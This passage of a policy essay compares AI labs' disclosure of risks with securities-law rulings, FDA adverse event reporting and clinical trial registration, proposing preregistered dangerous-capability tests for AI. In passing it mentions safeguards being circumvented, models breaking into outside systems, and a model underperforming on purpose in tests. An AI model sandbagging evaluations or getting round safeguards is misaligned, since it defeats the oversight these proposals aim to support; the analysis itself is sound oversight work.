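A company can get into legal trouble by warning investors that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug, shareholders sued. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the main claims go ahead, even though Alphabet had fixed the bug before filing the reports. The court reasoned that a warning about purely future risks can mislead investors if the risk has already come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

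The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already obtained data on millions of users without their consent, and shareholders alleged that Facebook knew. Facebook argued that the episode had not yet hurt its business when it wrote the warning. The court held that presenting improper access as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

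Other courts are more forgiving. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, the Sixth Circuit thought a reasonable investor would infer little about a company's present condition from a warning about future harm. That reasoning is hard to defend when the company knows the harm has already happened. A homeowner who knows the basement is flooded misleads a buyer by saying that it "could flood".

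Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit's territory, wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That wording avoids the mistake Alphabet and Facebook allegedly made, but a reader still cannot tell whether people have got round the safeguards twice or every day. The two rulings push companies to admit that a risk has come true, but do not require a full account of every occasion.

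Securities liability rules may also affect how hard a lab looks for incidents. Suits under Rule 10b-5, like those against Alphabet and Facebook, require proof of intent or recklessness, so a lab that never searches its records has some protection. It has no such protection under Section 11. If Anthropic had gone public in June, before it found any of the four break-ins, a warning that its models "could" enter outside systems might have exposed it to a claim over the January incident. A lab that is about to go public therefore has a financial reason to search its test logs first.

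### Costs to people outside the company

Anthropic's warnings concern harm to its own business, because Item 105 requires only that. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic did not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. He worked with Oxfam on a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of human skills.

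Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to show who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors need this too, because customers' productivity gains look larger than they are if nobody counts the cost of checking.

The proposal has some basis in existing law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires it to report on how it has served those people, but only every two years and only to stockholders. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

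But Anthropic did not build the Dutch fraud algorithm he cites, and a single lab cannot easily report on harms that a whole industry causes. The idea works better for a lab's own models. For instance, Anthropic could publish its estimate of the damage a stolen model might do to outsiders, including damage that no court could make it pay for. The statement would also have to come out more often than every two years to be useful for new capabilities.

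Anthropic's filing also has defenders. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the transparency required of listed companies is one of the strengths of American markets. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". The best argument for that view is that Anthropic took a legal risk by writing these things down. Under section 11, buyers could in principle recover up to the price at which Anthropic offered the shares. Few companies risk that much money on the accuracy of a voluntary safety report. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", but repeated some of them anyway.

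That defence holds for the kinds of danger Anthropic described, but it is weaker on their size. Candour also hurts Anthropic less than it would hurt most companies, because Anthropic sells itself to business customers as the careful lab.

### The offering in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the SEC requires a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before the roadshow, in which it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic made its filing public exactly 15 days before its roadshow. It launched the roadshow on November 10, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026), and had completed the offering by December.

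The 93 pages of risks in the prospectus evidently did not deter buyers. The final price was $83, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

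Anthropic now has the reporting duties of a public company. Its annual report for 2026, with a new set of risk factors, is due by the end of March 2027. It must then disclose any material changes to those risk factors in its quarterly reports, which Alphabet failed to do.

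## Adverse event reporting for drugs

Drug companies must tell the FDA, the US drug regulator, about certain harms to patients within a fixed number of days, even if the harm affected only one patient and doesn't threaten the company's profits. In 2025, a report written at the request of California's governor proposed a similar system for AI. The drug system is decades old, so there is good evidence of what it catches and what it misses.

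### During a trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* ("investigational new drug") sets out what the company, known as the sponsor, must then report. It defines an adverse event as anything medically bad that happens to a person in association with the drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. Patients in trials often fall ill, so the rule requires urgent reports only for events that are serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug.

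- **Serious** events include death, an immediate risk of death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. An event that could lead to one of these without treatment may also count, such as convulsions that a patient has at home.
- **Unexpected** events are ones missing from the investigator brochure, in which the sponsor tells the trial's doctors what it knows about the drug. An event also counts if it is more severe or more specific than the brochure says. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.
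- **Suspected** means that some evidence points to the drug as the cause. One case is enough if the event is rare and typical of drug reactions, as some severe skin reactions are. One or a few cases can also be enough for something unusual in that kind of patient, such as a ruptured tendon. If the event is common in such patients anyway, the sponsor has to compare groups, and it reports only if the event is more frequent among those taking the drug.

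When an event meets all three conditions, the sponsor must notify the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug within 15 calendar days. If the event was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 days. The 15 days start when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies, a weakness shared by the four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents. The 7-day period starts when the sponsor first receives the information, so a slow internal review does not extend the deadline.

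Sponsors must also report within 15 days any animal or laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people, such as cancer, even if somebody else ran the test. The same deadline applies if a serious reaction already listed in the brochure becomes markedly more frequent.

### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company to send the FDA an "alert report" on every serious and unexpected event within 15 days of first hearing of it. An event is "unexpected" if the drug's official label does not list it.

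After a drug is approved, a company must report an adverse event, such as a death, even if it is convinced that the drug didn't cause it. This makes sense because the company now hears of cases one at a time from scattered doctors, and it could explain each of them away. Events that come from a study still have to be reported only if the company suspects that the drug caused them.

Everything else goes into periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The table shows how the rules treat four invented events.

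| Event | During a trial | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| A headache, which the brochure and label list | No urgent report | Periodic report |
| A hospital stay for hepatitis, which they list | No urgent report, unless such cases have become markedly more frequent | Periodic report |
| Near-fatal death of liver tissue, when they list only hepatitis | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |
| One elderly patient's heart attack, which they do not list | No urgent report, unless a comparison of groups points to the drug | Within 15 days |

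Defining "unexpected" by the label gives companies a reason to disclose risks early, since a harm on the label no longer needs an urgent report. But a listed harm can become more common without triggering an urgent report, so FDA staff have to look for known harms that turn up unusually often.

Both rules state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which partly addresses the worry that candid reports invite lawsuits. Companies must keep their records, including raw data, for ten years. If a company fails to keep records or file reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, ending its sale.

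### How the FDA finds a signal

Drug companies have to report adverse events, while most reports from doctors and patients are voluntary. FDA (2024), in its guide to best practices for safety surveillance, tells staff to screen incoming reports every week for a new drug's first three years on the market. After that, they screen weekly only for selected events and run a statistical search of all the drug's reports at least once a year. They look for signals, meaning information that suggests a new link between a drug and a harm strongly enough to justify checking.

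The basic statistical tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The FDA's white paper on data mining gives the formula:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports that link the drug to the event, and b is the number that link it to any other event. For all other products, c and d are the corresponding counts.

Suppose the database holds 200 reports about a new painkiller, and 10 of them mention liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports about other products, and 1,000 of those mention liver failure. So a is 10, b is 190, c is 1,000 and d is 99,000:

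PRR = (10 / 200) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5

Liver failure makes up five times as large a share of reports for the painkiller as for other drugs, so someone should read the painkiller's ten liver failure reports.

The ratio misleads when there are few reports. A drug with only two reports, one of them about liver failure, would score 50. The FDA therefore uses an adjusted method that pulls scores towards 1 when there are few cases. In the white paper's data, some combinations of drug and event had only one report, which was 10,000 times as many as expected, but their adjusted scores were close to 1.

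A bigger problem is that the formula uses the number of reports but not the number of people who took the drug. If 10,000 people took the painkiller, ten liver failures mean a risk of 1 in 1,000. If 10 million took it, the risk is 1 in 1 million. The PRR is 5 in both cases. It can also change when the risk does not. If patients had not reported 100 headaches, b would be 90 and the PRR would be 10, with the same number of liver failures. The white paper therefore warns against treating the PRR as a measure of risk or as proof of a cause.

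FDA staff can also divide the number of reports by the estimated number of prescriptions to get a rough rate. But the two figures come from different sources, and the number of reports is usually far below the number of cases.

### The missing reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions. For each study, it calculated the share of those reactions that had never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

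To see what this does to the painkiller's ten reports, divide by the share of cases that get reported:

- If 82% are missing, there were about 56 cases.
- If 94% are missing, there were about 167.
- If 98% are missing, there were 500.

The true number could be nine times higher at one end of this range than at the other, and readers cannot tell from the reports which end is right.

Doctors often fail to report even serious reactions. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% of cases went unreported. The reporting rate also varies widely from place to place. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study that found Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. In an Australian hospital, staff reported 72% of 81 severe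 skin reactions, so the same correction for missing reports would not fit both.

Hazell and Shakir studied systems that depend on voluntary reports, so their figures mostly reflect what doctors did. Stricter duties for companies would not have helped much, because a company cannot pass on a case it never hears about. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting. Drug companies have been at fault too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented incidents in which they disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

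### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a well-known case in which spontaneous reports (those doctors and patients send in on their own initiative) came too late. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency had approved Vioxx in May 1999, when safety data from about 5,000 patients taking the drug did not show an increase in heart attacks or strokes.

Merck then ran VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. The trial had no placebo group, because the patients could not go without pain relief, so either Vioxx might cause heart attacks or naproxen might prevent them. The second explanation initially prevailed. The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, after which a heart attack on Vioxx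 was arguably no longer "unexpected". In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial in patients at risk of colon polyps showed more heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx from the eighteenth month of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that September.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, traced when reports linking Vioxx to heart attacks appeared in the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports. The first report of a heart attack that named Vioxx as the suspected cause arrived at the end of 2003, more than four years after approval. The adjusted score crossed the threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The database eventually received 2,422 such reports, 93% of them about heart attacks from before the withdrawal.

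So the heart attacks had been happening, but few doctors had blamed the drug, because heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis. Many reports came in once the news was out, perhaps with encouragement from lawyers.

Patadia and colleagues also searched health records covering 30 million people in several European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, the risk of a heart attack in these records was 4.5 times as high while people were taking Vioxx as when they were not. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of British family doctors' records in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (rofecoxib is the generic name for Vioxx). For patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared Vioxx use in the three months before with use in earlier periods. The danger showed up within two years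 of launch, but took three years to show up when they instead compared these patients with other Vioxx users.

Both teams knew what they were looking for. Patadia and colleagues also concede that their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and that in real time the records would have lagged by six months to a year. Even with that delay, the records would have given a warning about three years before the spontaneous reports did. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, David Graham cited his FDA team's estimate that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and called it extremely conservative.

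Spontaneous reports work better when the harm is unusual. The FDA's white paper describes a search of dietary supplement reports that identified liver damage among users of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss product. Medical records showed that the timing was consistent with Hydroxycut being the cause and that most patients had no other apparent cause. The maker recalled the product in May 2009. In another case, doctors treated two thyroid drugs as interchangeable in children for over 60 years until reports showed that one, propylthiouracil, was far more strongly associated with severe liver injury.

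### The 2026 overhaul

In March 2026 the FDA began to replace its databases with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. In its announcement, the FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. It covers drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, with medical devices, food and tobacco due to follow by the end of May. The FDA says on its website that the system will also handle reports of regulatory misconduct and submissions from whistleblowers.

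Researchers outside the FDA can now spot a cluster up to three months sooner. But faster publication does not address the 94% of reactions that nobody reports, and it may make the figures harder to interpret. The Vioxx case showed that publicity can prompt a surge of reports about old cases, and real-time data give journalists and lawyers more opportunities to generate that publicity. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the FDA itself acknowledges significant limits on what the data can show.

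### The California proposal

In June 2025, before California had passed its frontier AI law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report, written mostly by academics, in September 2024. It says that anyone designing such a system has to decide which events to report, what to say about them, who must or may report, and who sees the results.

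One proposal would require developers to report harms and let users do so voluntarily. The system would begin with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms to limit trivial reports, which the Frontier Model Forum also worries about. The agency in charge would review the reports and widen the criteria if necessary. It would share reports with agencies that know the relevant field, which could often act under laws they already enforce. Reports could stay confidential to protect trade secrets, though agencies might pass anonymised findings to other developers.

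Bommasani and colleagues expect adverse event reporting to be cheaper than most regulation, because a developer pays only when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that reading the reports is not cheap. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, expects its mandatory reports on cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues also note that many people ignore reporting duties, and suggest legal protection for those who comply. They think reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to fix.

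Experience with drug regulation suggests that the proposal's list of reportable harms is too narrow. Bommasani and colleagues say that a main benefit of reporting is that regulators can learn of harms nobody anticipated, but developers working from a narrow list would have no duty to report those. Drug rules avoid this problem by setting a threshold for severity without restricting the type of harm. An AI version could require a report of any serious harm that the model's system card does not describe. Developers that described risks frankly in their system cards would then have fewer urgent reports to file, as drug companies do when their labels are frank about side effects.

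Another suggestion is that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. Drug companies get no such exemption, and Vioxx is a good argument against one. Its maker tested it on thousands of people before approval and missed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

### How far the analogy holds

A Vioxx pill from 2003 had the same active ingredient as one from 1999, so reports from different years could be added together. AI labs replace their models much more often than drugmakers replace their drugs, and may change a model's safeguards or tools without changing its name. Reports about a model's January version may therefore be of little use in judging its June version. The FDA's report form has fields for the dose and lot number, and an AI form would need fields for the exact version, the safeguards in force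 and the tools the model had.

On the same form, the reporter states whether the harm stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient took it again. Doctors can rarely give the drug again just to test this. A lab that has kept its logs can often rerun the model on the same task, so a few good AI reports could provide stronger evidence than a few drug reports.

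Labs that run a model on their own servers also have a better denominator than the FDA, because they know how often people use the model. Nobody has that figure once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone can then run a copy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting such models could publish how often people download or use them.

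With AI, it is harder to know who has been harmed, and by what. A patient knows which pills they took, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email is unlikely to know whether a model wrote it, or which one. The fraudster knows but will not report it. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Their definition of an adverse event includes overdose and abuse, but the FDA's guide warns that these reports are hard to evaluate, because much of the abuse happens outside the health system and only the person abusing the drug knows the key facts.

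Fraud is also common without AI, so a model's contribution to it could go unnoticed, as Vioxx's contribution to heart attacks did. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server is more like Hydroxycut liver damage, unusual enough that someone will ask what caused it. User reports could work for that kind of event. For fraud, a regulator would do better to ask labs to search their own logs, the nearest equivalent of the European health records.

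The analogy to AI is weakest for harms that have not happened yet. Companies file alert reports on approved drugs only after something has happened to a patient, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) needs several such cases to be useful. That is tolerable when each case harms one person, but if a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first report could come after thousands of deaths. The drug rules' definition of "life-threatening" also excludes an event that would have killed the patient only if it had been more severe, so applying it to AI would leave out many near misses.

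The rule on animal and laboratory tests is a much better precedent for AI, because it requires a report before anyone is hurt. Under a similar rule, a lab would have 15 days to report a test showing that its model could help someone make a weapon, including a test by an outside evaluator. The rule would have to cover models used only inside the lab, because the drug rule applies to a company that has already asked the FDA for permission to give the drug to people, and labs can use a model internally without asking anyone. It would also have to cover risks to people who may never have used the model, such as the victims of a pathogen, because the drug rule is limited to risks to "humans exposed to the drug".

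Publication would also need different rules. The FDA can put its reports online in real time because criminals have little use for news that a painkiller damages the liver. But if a public report showed that a particular model can find flaws in a particular operating system, hackers would know which model to steal or trick. Reports on dangerous capabilities would fit better with the arrangement for drug trials, in which the sponsor sends its findings to the FDA and to the doctors giving patients the drug.

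## Registration of clinical trials and their results

During a drug trial, the company sends urgent safety reports to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial. Other doctors used to learn the trial's results only if somebody published them. Now the company lists each trial in a public registry near the start, so outsiders can see when the results fail to appear. AI labs have much of the freedom that drug companies used to have, because they choose and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and largely decide which results to publish.

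### Unpublished trials

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant it sold as Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but had published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). He also accused it of misleading the public about whether Paxil made young people more suicidal. That August the company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*.

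But the company had already given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials, as Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out, and had presented the available negative results at medical conferences. Most of the doctors prescribing Paxil to children still did not have the data, and a rule that required companies to tell only the regulator would not have changed that.

Because companies must send the FDA their trials when they seek approval, researchers can compare the FDA's files with the journals. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving over 12,000 patients. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their counts:

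| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 74 | 51 | 48 |

Companies had left 23 of the 74 trials (31%) unpublished. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

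Publishing every trial would not have removed all the bias. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial appeared in a journal, yet the drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data. One cause of such gaps is that authors can choose which analyses to publish. Of the 105 trials examined in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, 52 had negative or questionable results. In ten of the 52, the published article presented the trial as a success by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome for a secondary one. Readers could not have noticed without knowing what the main outcome was supposed to be.

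### What sponsors must register, and when

Medical journals made the first strong push for trial registration. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if it had been registered publicly before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. It gave anyone who wanted to publish in a leading journal a reason to register, but it gave no such reason to companies that planned to withhold their results.

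Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required sponsors of many trials to register them and post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Library of Medicine. The detailed rule took effect only in 2017. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) limits these requirements to trials with a US connection that test FDA-regulated drugs or devices, and exempts phase 1 drug trials, the small early studies that mainly check safety. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies listed by July 2024 fell outside the law.

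A sponsor has to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to Covington's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results* (2016). The entry includes the hypothesis, the number of patient groups, how the trial assigns patients to them, and the planned enrolment. For each primary outcome, meaning the result that matters most, the sponsor names the measure, the metric and when it will take the measurement. If the sponsor stops a trial early, it has to say why.

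Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. A company testing an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, can ask for more time by certifying before the year is up that it is seeking FDA approval or may do so later. According to LexBlog's *Compliance deadlines for new ClinicalTrials.gov requirements explained* (2016), the results are then due 30 days after approval, or two years after the certification if that comes first. If a trial reached primary completion on March 1, 2024, and the company certified on the last possible day, its results would be due by March 1, 2027, unless it received a separate extension.

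When a trial tests an unapproved medical device, the sponsor registers the trial on time, but the registry withholds the entry from the public until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. The government therefore has a dated record of the plan before competitors can see it.

### Compliance

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial whose results were due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of these 4,209 trials, and on time for 40.9%. The other 1,523 trials had no results. Companies reported better than universities and hospitals, and large sponsors much better than small ones. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. These figures exclude another 666 trials that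 had permission to delay, about 14% of those that would otherwise have been due.

Reporting now seems better, but still not good. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. The methods differ, so neither figure shows exactly how much has changed since 2019, when 36% were missing. Results are still late even for successful products. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

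Sponsors can also weaken the system in less obvious ways. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered only 64% of 1,091 trials in advance. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry results with articles on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials.

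The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for each trial, which inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by the time of the 2020 study. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. The FDA first sends a private warning called a pre-notice, then a public notice of noncompliance, and can impose fines if the sponsor does not correct the problem within 30 days of the notice. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had asked for at least 250 a year, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists only eight public notices since 2021 and no fines.

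TranspariMED partly blames the drafting of the law, because FDA staff have to search a trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the agency tried an easier approach, sending automated emails to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind the petition, worried that this might be "more symbolic than substantive". In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED's page, updated in November, still shows no fines.

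Even so, registration has probably helped. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison with newer antidepressants and found that selective reporting persisted but had become less severe. The study could not show that registration was the reason, since the industry faced lawsuits and bad publicity in the same years. The clearest benefit is that people outside the FDA can now count the missing results and name the sponsors, which they could not have done for Glaxo's paediatric trials in 2003.

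### Registering a test for a dangerous capability

The last column below shows an invented entry that a lab might file before testing whether its new model can break into software.

| What the sponsor registers | Drug trial | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drug and dose | Exact model version, with its safeguards switched off |
| Design | Patient groups and enrolment | 50 programs the model has never seen, 20 attempts at each |
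| Main measure | Change in depression score after eight weeks | Number of programs for which it writes a working attack |
| Threshold | Not required | 15 of 50 |
| Planned action | Not required | Tell the government, and delay release until outside testers fail to get round the safeguards |
| Results due | One year after primary completion | 30 days after the planned end of the test |

The AI entry needs a threshold and a planned action because a lab usually decides for itself whether to release a model. For drugs, the FDA decides whether a product goes on sale, so the manufacturer does not have to say in advance what it will do with a bad result.

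A lab would also have to register earlier than a drug company does, before the first run of the AI test. A drug company has 21 days after the first patient enrols to register, and it learns little about a depression treatment in that time, but a lab could finish the whole AI test in an afternoon.

If the model succeeds on 17 programs and the lab then raises the threshold to 20, the registry shows the change beside the original entry. It would also show a switch to a harder main measure, much as outcomes were changed in those ten antidepressant articles. If the lab shelves the test, the entry stays in the registry with no result. Leaving it marked "ongoing" would not delay the due date, which depends on the planned end of the test. Releasing the model without the promised checks would break a public commitment.

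Registration would also expose repeated attempts to get a reassuring score. Imagine that a model's true ability is above the threshold, but its scores vary and it has a 20% chance of falling below on any one run. A lab that runs the test once gets a falsely reassuring result 20% of the time. If it runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance is much higher:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

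Readers could discount that score if they knew about the other four runs.

Enforcement should be easier than it is for drugs, because the FDA has to police thousands of sponsors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The rule could cover every test that a lab cites in deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release or use internally, so that officials don't have to study each file to work out which tests are covered. But the drug law's fines would be too small. At $12,103 a day, hiding a result for a year would cost a lab about $4.4 million, a trivial sum for a company the size of Anthropic.

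### What registration would miss

A lab could run a test in secret and register it only if the result was favourable. Drug companies have more trouble doing this because trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and patients, while an AI test may leave no trace outside the lab's computers. Requiring labs to file test plans before a model finishes training would make this harder, though they could still try the tests on unfinished versions. Outside evaluators with access to the lab's logs could look for unregistered runs.

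A weak test is harder to deal with. AI researchers call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", which includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools or training it further on the task. Our invented lab's model might succeed on 5 programs with a simple prompt and 22 after specialists have spent a week on elicitation. If the lab registers the simple prompt and reports a score of 5, it has followed its plan and reported the result truthfully, even though the model can score well over the threshold.

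Test results also become outdated. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, points out that researchers don't yet understand how improvements added after a model's main training, including better tools and prompts, will affect its performance. A model may therefore cross a threshold months after failing to reach it in a registered test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) examines the premise, behind many safety arguments, that a model that doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. Registration does nothing to support that premise, and the model might even underperform on purpose.

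A registry could at least make weak elicitation visible. Drug entries describe the treatment, often including the dose, so a specialist can object if a company compares its product with too low a dose of a rival's. An AI entry could state the tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the hours of expert work. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a guide to good practice, accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation properly by the time the model crosses a danger threshold. The lab could therefore register the score at which it will switch from weak elicitation to the full evaluation. If outside testers then get much higher scores from the same model, the registry entry will help them work out why.

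A plan covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test, so labs would still have to report surprises separately, as drug companies do when a trial turns up an unexpected harm.

### Existing proposals

Several recent papers recommend a similar practice for AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. It proposes that before deciding whether to deploy a model, developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy, and the criteria for the decision.

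The success rate a test can detect deserves more attention. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row in about one test out of 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 straight failures don't show that a model is harmless. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, a lab would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and an attacker with a script can easily make that many attempts. Once a lab has to state the rate it wants to detect, anyone can check whether it has planned enough attempts.

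*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage. Its checklist covers whether the people who built a test first filed a public, timestamped plan stating what the test would measure, what claims it would support and how they would choose or exclude tasks. This guards against dropping tasks because a model does well on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that developers often publish results from tests they built privately, with little documentation. Better reports would help readers judge the tests a lab published, but would not reveal the ones it left out.

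*Reproducibility* (2025) favours a preregistration mandate for AI research in general, though it notes that researchers in other fields have found the practice stressful and slow. It would have publishers and reviewers impose the mandate, as medical journal editors did in 2005. That could work for universities, but frontier labs publish system cards on their own websites and don't need a journal's permission. A government could require registration instead. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries of frontier models, and test plans could go into the same database. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of some risk assessments, and test plans could be attached to those.

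### Secrecy and speed

Labs may object that registering a hacking test, for example, tells competitors that a new model is nearly ready, and perhaps what it is good at. As under the medical device rule, a lab could file its plan with the government on time and the public could see it later. The lab could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone edits a single word. When the plan comes out, readers can recompute the code to confirm that the lab has not altered the text. Every hash would need a date by which the lab must reveal the plan, because otherwise a lab could file ten plans and reveal only the most flattering one.

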